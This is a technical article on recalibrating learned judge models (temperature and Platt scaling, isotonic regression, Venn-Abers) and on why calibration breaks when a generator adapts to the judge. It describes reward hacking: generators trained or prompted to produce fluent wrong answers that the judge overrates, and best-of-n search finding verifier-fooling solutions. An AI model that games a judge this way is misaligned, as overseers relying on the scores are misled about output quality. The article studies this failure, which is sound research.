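# Post-hoc recalibration of learned judges and its failure under strategically shifted inputs

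## Judges, generators and calibrated scores

A learned judge is a model that scores the outputs of another model. When no program can check an output directly, developers use judges to compare two chatbots, filter training data, choose among several drafts, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the output is good. Raw scores are often inaccurate as probabilities because language models that act as judges tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy is post-hoc recalibration, in which developers use a batch of outputs with trusted verdicts to fit a function that converts each raw score into a corrected probability, without changing the judge.

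Such a function can have as few as one parameter, and it often works well on outputs like those in the batch. But training a model against the judge, or keeping only the outputs with the highest scores, changes the mix of outputs and tends to shift it towards whatever the judge overrates.

### A judge for mathematical answers

School mathematics is a convenient running example because answers can be checked against a key. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early judge of this kind at OpenAI for GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a language model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these marks to output the probability that a solution is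 correct.

The verifier is the judge. The generator is the model, or the selection procedure around a model, whose outputs the judge scores. The reinforcement-learning literature calls it the policy. The label is the trusted verdict that the score should predict. Here it comes from an answer key, but elsewhere it may come from a human or a stronger model. Even trusted labels can be flawed. Cobbe and colleagues' labels, for example, counted solutions as correct if they reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning. A held-out set is a collection of labelled outputs not used to train the judge. Recalibration needs one because a model usually looks more reliable on its training examples than on other data.

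A judge no longer needs special training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gives an ordinary language model a GSM8K problem and a proposed solution, without the reference answer, and asks whether the final answer is correct. The raw score G is the model's next-word score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Wang then corrects this score with Platt scaling, one of several methods for fitting such a correction. The corrected score is σ(aG + b), where the logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Wang fits a and b to labelled solutions that two small generators wrote before any reinforcement learning, two from each generator for each of 1,000 problems.

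Wang then trained the generator with the corrected score as the reward. The judge had 3 billion parameters and the generator half a billion. The acceptance threshold, which Wang set before training, let through 80% of correct answers. The judge at first accepted 57% of the generator's answers to fresh test problems. After 150 training steps it accepted 91%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The judge and the map did not change during training. A control run with the true labels as reward also gave this small generator no detectable gain, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about the judge. The large rise in acceptance without any improvement in the answers is the relevant evidence.

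In one of Wang's examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored such an answer from a larger generator. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The generator correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The corrected score for this answer was 0.82.

### Calibration belongs to a judge and a distribution

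Let X be everything the judge receives (the problem and the proposed solution), S the score it assigns, and Y the label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A recalibration map g turns S into a corrected probability g(S). The corrected score is calibrated when

E[Y | g(S)] = g(S).

Corrected scores are perfectly calibrated if 80% of all outputs with a corrected score of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value that occurs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives this definition for a pair (X, Y) drawn from a distribution P.

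Calibration is defined by an expectation over a distribution P, and for a judge, P is the stream of problems and solutions that reach it. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) therefore defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated "w.r.t." a given distribution. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), calibration depends only on the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes. The judge affects this joint distribution by determining which score a given solution gets, and the generator affects it by determining which solutions there are to score.

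Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.8 both to sound solutions and to fluent ones with an error in the last sum. If 80 of every 100 solutions with that score are sound, the judge is calibrated at 0.8. If the generator then changes so that only 40 of every 100 are sound, the judge still scores each solution as before, but 0.8 now overstates the fraction that are sound by 0.4. Calibration therefore depends on the distribution of solutions as well as on the judge, a point Afrin and Shihab (2026) make about language-model judges in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

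### Ranking, and three measures of error

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of that ability. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct output gets a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means separation no better than chance.

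AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing map leaves it unchanged, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Halving every score, for example, preserves the ranking but makes the probabilities wrong. A good map can correct the probabilities, but it cannot make the judge detect an error it missed. In Wang's experiments, AUROC before training ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across pairs of judge and generator, and no strictly increasing map could have narrowed that range. AUROC also varies with the distribution; the 3-billion-parameter judge reached 0.84 on the smaller generator's answers and 0.81 on the larger one's.

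Three numbers recur in the experiments:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of correct outputs at that probability, E[ |E[Y | g(S)] − g(S)| ].
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the label, E[(g(S) − Y)²].
- Log loss is the average of −log of the probability that the judge gave to the label that turned out true, so a confident miss costs a great deal.

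Lower is better for all three, but only the Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a proper rule reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, whereas always predicting the overall accuracy can push ECE towards zero.

Take a generator that is right 33% of the time and a "judge" that answers 0.33 to everything. Among the outputs with score 0.33, which is all of them, 33% are correct. So the calibration error is zero. The score is also useless for choosing between solutions: AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold accepts either everything or nothing. The Brier score exposes this. Write η for the actual frequency of correct outputs at a given corrected score. Then

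Brier score = E[(g(S) − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

The first term is squared miscalibration. The second measures how mixed correct and incorrect outputs are at each score. For the constant judge, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.33 × 0.67, about 0.22, the worst value a calibrated score can have at that accuracy. A perfect judge gets 0 on both. Even the constant judge is calibrated only for this generator. If accuracy falls to 25%, as it did in Wang's run, its calibration error rises to 0.08.

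ECE is also hard to estimate reliably. Researchers sort scores into bins and compare averages within each bin, which can give a badly misleading result. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in which the true labels alternate between blocks of 0s and 1s, while the scores are all slightly different but very close to 0.5. The exact calibration error is 1/2, but the estimate with two bins is near zero because the labels in each bin average to about 0.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that when scores vary continuously, no method can give an upper bound on the exact ECE that is both valid for every distribution and informative. Reported ECE values are therefore best read as binned summaries, and a low one is weaker evidence than a low Brier score.

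### Three uses of a score

How much any of this matters depends on what someone does with the score.

The simplest use of a judge's scores is ranking, where a system draws several candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a strictly increasing correction doesn't change which candidate is selected. Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier this way to pick one solution out of 100. Recalibration can improve this procedure only if it can reorder the candidates, perhaps by using more information than the score.

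Accepting outputs above a threshold is different because the decision depends on the score's actual value. A rule such as "accept if the probability of being correct is at least 0.5" makes sense for calibrated scores but can be far off for others. A correction can move outputs across the threshold without changing their order, and this sometimes makes decisions worse. Afrin and Shihab tried a Platt map fitted on other tasks, in a setting where the judge could abstain at a cost of 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected cost of decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. If the user applies the same map to the threshold, the accepted set stays the same.

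The third use is averaging the scores of many outputs to estimate how good a generator is. If the score is calibrated on that generator's outputs, the mean score equals the true accuracy. The mean can also be right when the score is not calibrated, because overrating in one range can offset underrating in another, so averaging requires less of the score than thresholding does. Comparisons between two generators can still easily go wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with nearly the same true accuracy on mathematics, 0.738 and 0.735. The raw averages from one judge, Mistral Large, are 0.776 and 0.822. The true difference, Gemma minus Qwen, is +0.003, but the judge's scores put it at −0.046, with an interval that excludes zero.

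A correction with one shared set of calibration data made the comparison worse, at −0.089. Corrections with separate data for each model brought it to between −0.037 and −0.007, depending on the method. The shared correction failed because the judge overrated one generator more than the other, even though nobody was trying to raise the judge's scores.

### Exchangeability and strategic shift

Most guarantees for recalibration require the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool of problems, even though these are not independent. For a judge, this means that someone who saw the held-out solutions and a new one in shuffled order would have no statistical way to tell which was new.

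Choosing the highest-scoring output breaks its exchangeability with held-out solutions, even when the generator and problems stay the same. Suppose there are 99 held-out solutions and one new solution from the same generator, with independent scores and no ties. The new solution has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. If it is instead the highest-scoring of 100 draws, that chance rises to 100/199, or about one half.

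This is a mild instance of strategic shift, a change in the judged outputs that arises because someone selects, trains or prompts the generator to score well. The generator need not intend the shift, since gradient descent is enough to produce it. Ordinary distribution shift, such as moving a judge from arithmetic to summaries, may make its scores too high or too low, but it does not select for the judge's mistakes. Strategic shift favours outputs that the judge overrates, because an overrated wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one with the same score.

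Selection filters the generator's outputs without changing its weights, so it can only return answers the generator has already written. It can still make results worse if there are too many candidates. Cobbe and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose better answers as the number of candidates grew to 400, and worse ones beyond that. They attribute the decline to larger searches finding solutions that fool the verifier.

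Training goes further because it can make extremely rare outputs common. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) deliberately trains a "sneaky prover" to write convincing but subtly incorrect solutions so that the verifier can learn from them. Wang's generators were not instructed to do this, but they still produced fluent wrong answers when rewarded with the judge's corrected score.

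Prompting requires neither many samples nor any training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) prompts the generator with the true answer and an instruction to maximise the verifier's confidence in an incorrect solution. Prompting can also leave a developer with less warning that recalibration is needed. A developer who runs the selection or training can collect fresh labels along the way, but an outsider can introduce a new prompt that takes effect at once.

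Failure is not inevitable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter generator against a 26-billion-parameter judge from their own company, FuturixAI. They fitted a Platt map on 1,024 labelled answers by four other models and then froze it. Over 100 training steps, the calibration error on the generator's own answers was 0.074, the average score stayed slightly below the true accuracy, and accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. In a separate run on problems that the generator initially mostly failed, the same map produced scores that were too high, averaging 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. That run changed the problems as well as the generator, so training may not have caused the overconfidence.

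This experiment and Wang's differ in the size of the judge, the difficulty of the problems and whether a penalty held the generator near its starting point, among other things, so we can't tell from the two alone why their results seem to contradict each other. Let P₀ be the distribution of outputs when we fit the map g, and P₁ the distribution after the generator has adapted to the judge. Fitting g makes E[Y | g(S)] close to g(S) under P₀, and the question is when it stays close under P₁.

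## How temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers are fitted

Fitting g means choosing one function from a family of candidates by comparing scores with labels on the calibration set, a sample from P₀. The common methods differ mainly in how large that family is. A small family needs few labels but may not contain the right curve, while a large one can follow almost any curve and so may fit noise in the sample.

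Five outputs are enough to work through each method by hand. Suppose the judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Five labels are too few to calibrate a judge in practice, but such a small sample makes the differences between the methods large and easy to see.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, the temperature T > 0. It works on the log-odds of the score, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)), which are 0 at s = 0.5 and run to infinity in both directions. The map divides the log-odds by T and converts the result back to a probability:

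g(s) = σ(logit(s)/T).

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which is the usual remedy for overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. A score of exactly 0.5 never moves, so temperature scaling leaves every yes-or-no verdict at that threshold unchanged and can't help a judge whose outputs at 0.5 are correct only 30% of the time. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test of whether forecasts are calibrated. Temperature scaling became standard for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that it beat more elaborate corrections on most of the image datasets tested.

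The fitting procedure picks the T that minimises log loss on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the judge misclassifies at least one calibration output, by scoring a wrong output above 0.5 or a correct one below it. At the minimum, the average log loss on the calibration set equals its expected value if the corrected probabilities were true. In the five-point example, the outputs at 0.4 and 0.6 are misclassified, and the minimum lies at T ≈ 0.77. The judge looks slightly underconfident on this tiny sample, so the map raises 0.9 to 0.95.

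If the calibration set contains no misclassified output, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T shrinks towards 0, and the map sends every score to 0 or 1. A small calibration set can easily contain no errors by chance. Afrin and Shihab fitted temperatures for judges on as few as 16 labels, and a judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time would get all 16 right in 44% of such samples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly to prevent this.

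Temperature scaling needs only the judge's probabilities, so it also works on a model whose internals are hidden. When a judge writes out its scores as numbers, some are exactly 0 or 1 and have infinite log-odds, so Afrin and Shihab move these scores inwards by one millionth. A wrong answer with a score of 1 then contributes 13.8 to the log loss at T = 1, six times as much as a wrong answer with a score of 0.9, so a few such answers can determine the fitted temperature.

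### Platt scaling and beta calibration

Platt scaling adds a second parameter that shifts all the log-odds by the same amount:

g(s) = σ(a logit(s) + b).

Setting b = 0 and a = 1/T gives temperature scaling. The shift b lets the map correct a judge that is too generous or too harsh overall. John Platt devised his method for support vector machines, whose raw outputs can be any real number, and used the raw output in place of logit(s). Wang's map for the mathematics judge has this original form.

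Platt scaling also minimizes log loss. At the minimum, the average corrected probability equals the share of correct outputs in the calibration set, which temperature scaling doesn't ensure. Fitting the five points gives a ≈ 1.29 and b ≈ 0.07, almost the same curve as before. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives a fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids the numerical difficulties of Platt's original algorithm.

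Platt also recommended softening the labels before fitting. He replaced each 1 with (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) and each 0 with 1/(k₋ + 2), where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs in the calibration set. In the example, the targets become 0.8 and 0.25, the slope a drops to 0.56, and the corrected value of a 0.9 score falls from 0.95 to 0.79. The adjustment is negligible with thousands of labels.

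The formula allows a to be negative, which would reverse the judge's ranking, so Afrin and Shihab require a ≥ 0. If the best fit to the labels would have a negative slope, the constrained fit has a = 0, and every output receives the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct outputs.

Beta calibration has three parameters. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies it to the combined verdicts of panels of judges in the form

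g(s) = σ(a log s + b log(1 − s) + c).

Platt scaling is the special case b = −a. Separate slopes allow a stronger correction near 1 than near 0, which suits a judge that is overconfident only when it approves. The values (1, −1, 0) leave the scores unchanged, and Li penalises departures from them to limit overfitting.

None of these parametric methods has a finite-sample guarantee of calibration. As labels accumulate, the fitted map approaches the member of its family with the lowest expected log loss. If the true curve lies outside the family, some error remains however many labels there are. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes a case in which the scores bunch tightly around two values, so a smooth S-shaped curve can produce only two distinct probabilities. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between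 0 and 1, the best such curve has a log loss of 0.81 (using base-2 logarithms), although 0.72 is possible.

A larger family of calibration functions can do much worse if labels are scarce. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and measured an expected calibration error of 16.5%. A temperature fitted on 5,000 held-out images reduced the error to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling that has about 10,000 parameters here, raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%. Judges that give only right-or-wrong verdicts largely avoid this problem, because with two classes matrix scaling reduces to Platt scaling, which has two parameters.

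### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S-shaped curve and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It picks the non-decreasing function g with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set, which also minimises log loss there. The solution is a step function whose number of steps depends on the data, so the number of parameters isn't fixed in advance.

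The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the solution exactly. It sorts the outputs by score, puts each distinct score in its own block and gives each block the average of its labels. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and averages their labels together. It repeats this until the averages no longer decrease. In the example the starting averages are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The only violation is between the second and third, which merge into a block with average 1/2, and the result is

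0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

Vovk and Petej (2012) prove in *Venn-Abers Predictors* that every fitted value is the average label of its block. An isotonic map is therefore always perfectly calibrated on the outputs used to fit it, and a calibration error of zero on that set is no evidence that the map works on new outputs. In the example, two correct answers were enough to give every score from 0.8 upwards a probability of 1, so a single new wrong answer in that range would make the log loss infinite. On Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, Vovk and colleagues found that isotonic regression fitted with 1,000 calibration examples had infinite log loss for all six classifiers they tried. Its Brier scores were unremarkable, and better than Platt scaling's for five of the six.

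Isotonic regression needs more labels than the parametric methods because it estimates each step from a separate block of data. If outputs in a block are correct 80% of the time, a value based on 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.04, and a judge's top scores may have far fewer labels. With two classes and enough data, isotonic regression can perform about as well as the parametric methods. When Guo and colleagues classified the sentiment of film reviews as one of two classes, using 872 calibration examples, isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 6.6% to 1.7% and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.8%.

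Isotonic regression also creates ties. After correction, the outputs the judge scored 0.8 and 0.9 have the same value, so a system that keeps the best candidate can no longer choose between them. AUROC on the five calibration points rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because the judge had ordered one pair wrongly, and a tie counts as half correct. That improvement comes from fitting to the same labels used to measure it, and on new outputs a tie can just as easily erase a correct ordering.

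Monotonicity alone doesn't determine the value between two calibration scores. In the example, a new output at 0.7 could receive any value from 0.5 to 1, so implementations use a convention to pick one. Vovk and Petej's implementation uses the value at the nearest calibration score.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction shows how much an isotonic fit depends on a single label. It is one of a class of methods called Venn predictors, and "Abers" comes from the initials of the researchers who introduced the underlying regression technique. Vovk and Petej's original version retrains the scoring model for every new case, which would be impractical for a large language model. Vovk and colleagues' inductive version does not retrain the scoring model, so it suits a frozen judge.

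For a new output with score s, Venn-Abers adds the pair (s, 0) to the calibration set, fits isotonic regression and records the fitted value at s as p₀. It then replaces the added pair with (s, 1), refits and records p₁. (These are probabilities for one output, unrelated to the distributions P₀ and P₁.) p₀ is always lower than p₁. The method has no parameters beyond the isotonic fit, and once the calibration scores are sorted, finding both values for any new output takes only a quick search.

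Take a new output with score 0.95. With label 0 the last three labels are 1, 1, 0, which the algorithm pools into one block, so p₀ = 2/3. With label 1 the last three are all 1, so p₁ = 1. When a user needs a single number, Vovk and colleagues merge the pair as

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

Here that is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75. The formula weights "incorrect" by 1 − p₀ and "correct" by p₁, then rescales the two weights to sum to 1. It minimises the larger of two regrets: the extra log loss from using p instead of p₀ when the output is incorrect, and from using p instead of p₁ when it is correct. The corresponding rule for squared error gives 0.72.

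Venn-Abers prediction has an exact guarantee, but it is easy to misread. Let Y be the true label of the new output and p_Y the member of the pair that this label picks out, so p₁ if the output is correct and p₀ if it is not. Vovk and colleagues prove that

E[Y | p_Y] = p_Y.

They state the result for independent draws from one distribution, but their proof needs only exchangeability.

Suppose someone sees the calibration outputs and the new output together, with all their true labels, but doesn't know which is new. The isotonic fit to this pool produces p_Y. Under exchangeability, each member of the pool is equally likely to be the new output. If the new output is in a block of three outputs, two of them correct, then its label is 1 with probability 2/3. The fitted value of the block is also 2/3, because each fitted value is the average label of its block.

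The user doesn't know Y, so they can't tell which member of the pair is calibrated. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the interval from p₀ to p₁ contains the true probability, although some summaries claim that it does. For example, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) states that the interval "is guaranteed to contain the true probability".

The Venn-Abers interval from p₀ to p₁ can miss the true probability that an output is correct. Suppose a judge gives every output the same score, half of all outputs are correct, and the calibration set has 99 labels, k of them 1. Isotonic regression then takes a plain average, so p₀ is k/100 and p₁ is (k + 1)/100. This interval contains 0.5 only if k is 49 or 50, which happens in 16% of calibration sets. The interval is 0.01 wide, while the standard error of the observed share is about 0.05. The validity theorem still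 holds, because it averages over calibration sets as well as over new outputs. For intervals, this averaging gives a weaker guarantee that the overall share of correct outputs lies between the expected values of p₀ and p₁.

The merged value loses the exact guarantee, but unlike plain isotonic regression, it is never 0 or 1, so its log loss is always finite. It also can't exceed 1 − 1/(k₊ + 2), so a corrected probability of 0.99 requires at least 98 correct outputs in the calibration set. In the Adult experiment with 1,000 calibration examples, the merged value had lower log loss than Platt scaling for all six classifiers.

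Manokhin and Grønhaug's larger comparison covers 21 classifiers on tabular data. Venn-Abers reduced log loss by 14% on average, beta calibration by nearly as much and Platt scaling by 10%, while isotonic regression slightly increased it. But Venn-Abers helped in only 63% of cases, Platt scaling helped in about half, and the strongest classifiers often got worse. Part of that harm may come from holding out a calibration set, which left less data for training the classifier. A judge that has already finished training loses no training data this way, so these results may understate how much the methods would help it.

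All these results concern binary labels (right or wrong). *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the method to unbounded numerical labels by combining it with conformal prediction, which produces sets or intervals with guaranteed coverage.

### Scores above the calibration range

A generator that adapts to a judge tends to push its scores upwards, sometimes beyond any score in the calibration set. The methods then differ sharply, because each must assign a probability where it has no labels. Here are the corrected values for new outputs in the five-point example, where the highest calibration score was 0.9:

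| Method | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Platt scaling | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Platt scaling, softened labels | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venn-Abers, merged | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

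Temperature and Platt scaling extrapolate beyond the calibration scores, so if the fitted slope is positive, a generator that raises its raw score also raises its corrected score. Softening the labels doesn't prevent this. The softened targets here are 0.25 and 0.8, yet Platt scaling corrects a new score of 0.95 to 0.85. Vovk and colleagues state that Platt's corrected values always lie between the two targets, but in this example that holds for the five calibration scores and not for every new score.

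For scores above the calibration range, isotonic regression returns its highest fitted value, which is 1 in this example. Venn-Abers also gives a constant result there, because its fit uses only the order of the scores. Any score above 0.9 yields the pair 2/3 and 1. Pushing a score even higher therefore doesn't change the output, but the probability assigned there may still be wrong.

The gap between p₀ and p₁ measures how far one additional label at an output's score would move the fit. This depends on how much calibration data lies nearby, so the gap does not reliably flag unfamiliar outputs. A new output at 0.7, well inside the calibration range, gets the pair 1/3 and 1, a gap twice as wide as the one at 0.999.

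With more calibration data, the gap between the two Venn-Abers probabilities can be small even where the judge is failing. Suppose the 99 highest scores in a large calibration set all belong to correct outputs, and outputs with lower scores are correct much less often. A new output that scores above them all gets the pair 0.99 and 1, which merges to 0.99. Suppose the generator then learns to write wrong answers that score as high, so that half the outputs in that range are wrong. The pair is still 0.99 and 1, because neither fit includes labels for the changed generator's outputs.

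## Why a correction of the score alone fails when the generator moves

A frozen map g gives every output with a given score the same corrected probability, whichever generator wrote it.

### What the map estimates

Let q(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) be the probability that output x is correct. Changing the generator doesn't change q. In the problem about Randy, Peter and Quincy, 31 is the wrong total whichever model writes it. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if it leaves q unchanged.

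A map fitted on scores and labels doesn't estimate q(x). Even with unlimited labels, the best it can do is match the share of correct outputs in each score band. The judge computes the score from x, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about the label from S. The share of correct outputs is therefore the average of q over the band:

E[Y | S = s] = E[q(X) | S = s].

This average weights each output by how often the generator produces it, so it can change while q and the judge stay fixed. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the share of outputs with score s that are correct stays the same if and only if E[q(X) | S = s] is the same under P₀ and P₁. The proof applies the equation above to each distribution in turn.

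Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, simulated such a failure with two clouds of points that had different shapes but the same q. They fitted isotonic regression on the first cloud. Among points with corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% were positive in the first cloud and nearly 100% in the second. The corrected scores were underconfident on the second cloud, which shows that covariate shift alone can cause either underconfidence or overconfidence. Strategic shift tends to cause overconfidence.

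### Two kinds of output in one score band

Suppose a score band contains two kinds of output. Sound solutions make up 90% of the held-out outputs in the band, and 95% of them are correct. The other 10% are persuasive errors, fluent solutions of which only 15% are correct. The share of correct outputs in the band is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87,

so a well-fitted map gives 0.87. Now suppose the generator changes until persuasive errors make up 80% of the band. The true share becomes

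0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31,

and the frozen map still gives 0.87.

No function of the score can separate the two kinds, because both have the same score. If the map assigns the band a value v, it is off by |v − 0.87| before the change and |v − 0.31| after it, and at least one of these is 0.28 or more. More labels from the old generator would only make the estimate of 0.87 more precise, and a more flexible family of maps wouldn't help either. Labels from the new generator would lower the value to 0.31 and restore calibration for now, but a threshold of 0.5 would then reject the sound solutions along with the errors.

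The held-out data do not reveal this. A second judge for which every output in the band is 87% likely to be correct would have the same distribution of score and label pairs as the first, and the same Brier score of 0.87 × 0.13, about 0.113. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits this remaining error into the variance of q within the band, called the grouping loss, and the uncertainty that would remain even if q were known exactly. The grouping loss is 0.058 for the first judge and 0 for the second, so only the first is vulnerable to a change in the mix.

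Estimating the grouping loss requires looking at the outputs themselves. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and compare the share of positives across regions at the same score, which gives a lower bound on the loss. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially under distribution shift. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same decomposition to language models' confidence in their answers.

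When answers are graded against a key, the potential damage is larger than the example suggests. Each final answer is either right or wrong, so q(x) is 0 or 1, and the 95% and 15% are averages over many answers. A band with a true share of 0.87 therefore contains some wrong outputs. A generator that could produce only those outputs could reduce the share to zero without changing any score.

### How selection and training change the mix

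For any one problem, best-of-n selection doesn't change the mix of correct and incorrect drafts within a score band. Suppose the generator writes n independent drafts of a solution and the highest-scoring one scores s. Given that score, knowing that the others scored lower doesn't change the chance that the winner is correct, so it is correct as often as any other draft of that problem with score s.

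Selection changes the mix of problems that the outputs in a score band come from. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard, and the judge gives every output in its top band the same score. On easy problems, 50% of drafts reach the top band, and 95% of those are correct. On hard problems, only 1% reach it, and 15% of those are correct. With one draft per problem, 2% of the outputs in the band come from hard problems, and 93% of the band is correct. With the best of 100 drafts, nearly every easy problem and 63% of hard ones yield an output in the band. Now 39% of the band comes from hard problems, and only 64% of it is correct. A map fitted on single drafts still gives 0.93. Fitting it on labelled winners of the same selection procedure would avoid this error, because those labels come from P₁.

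Reinforcement learning has a similar effect in theory. The usual objective is the average reward minus γ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, the ideal solution produces each output with probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(u/γ),

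where π₀ is its probability under the starting generator and u is its reward. Two solutions to one problem with equal scores get equal rewards, so their relative frequency doesn't change. But training has more room to raise scores on hard problems, where few outputs scored highly at the start, so these problems come to supply more of the top band.

Actual training can also change the mix of sound solutions and persuasive errors within a single problem, because it adjusts weights that affect all outputs at once and usually stops before reaching the optimum. Both kinds of answer receive the same reward if they fall in the same score band, so the reward doesn't prevent one from replacing the other. Prompting can have a more direct effect, because people can craft inputs that flip a judge's verdict without improving the answer.

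### Why the ranking survives, and when it doesn't

Recalibration also leaves many of the generator's incentives unchanged. A strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking of any set of candidates, including ties, so the highest-scoring candidate stays the same. If best-of-n picks persuasive errors with the raw score, it picks the same ones with the corrected score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Whether or Where?* that the average quality of the selected outputs depends on the scores only through their ranks.

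A threshold on the corrected score is also just a threshold on the raw score. If g is continuous as well as strictly increasing, and t is a value it can reach, then

g(s) ≥ t exactly when s ≥ g⁻¹(t).

With a temperature of 2, for example, accepting outputs with a corrected score of at least 0.8 means accepting those with a raw score of at least 0.94. Recalibration can help a developer choose a sensible cutoff, but every acceptance rule based on the corrected score is equivalent to one based on the raw score. In the band with two kinds of output, each of these rules accepts both kinds or rejects both.

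Isotonic regression is an exception because it creates ties. These can help when the highest scores are less accurate than those just below them. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, and choosing at random from the merged group gives its average accuracy instead of the lower accuracy at the top. But the map is still a function of the score alone, so it can still fail when the mix of outputs at a given score changes.

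Maps that use features besides the score can reorder candidates and may be able to separate sound solutions from persuasive errors. Those features must describe the output to change which candidate best-of-n selects. A map that uses only the score and the problem's difficulty can set different thresholds for different problems, but if it is strictly increasing in the score, best-of-n still selects the same candidate on each problem.

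In reinforcement learning, the size of a reward matters as well as its rank. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of beating a reference answer. With γ = 1, training multiplies the frequency of the second answer relative to the first by about 10 if the reward is the log-odds of that probability, but by only 1.01 if the reward is its log. Both rewards rank the answers identically, but the log-odds reward strongly favours the second answer because of a difference that the judge may not be able to measure reliably.

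If the reward is the log-odds, the formula for the ideal solution shows that temperature scaling, which divides every reward by T, has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by T. The shift b in Platt scaling has no effect, because it multiplies the weight of every output by the same constant.

A correction can also change the speed of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward varies little among the outputs the generator is likely to produce, even if the reward ranks every pair correctly. Halving all rewards cuts their variance to a quarter. A correction that compresses the scores can therefore slow both real improvement and the exploitation of the judge's errors.

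Some training methods undo part or all of the correction. Wang subtracts the mean from the rewards in each group of eight answers and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels any linear rescaling but not the curve of the logistic function. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its quantile among the starting generator's outputs for the same prompt, so a strictly increasing correction applied beforehand has no effect. With either method, two outputs with the same score for the same problem still earn the same reward.

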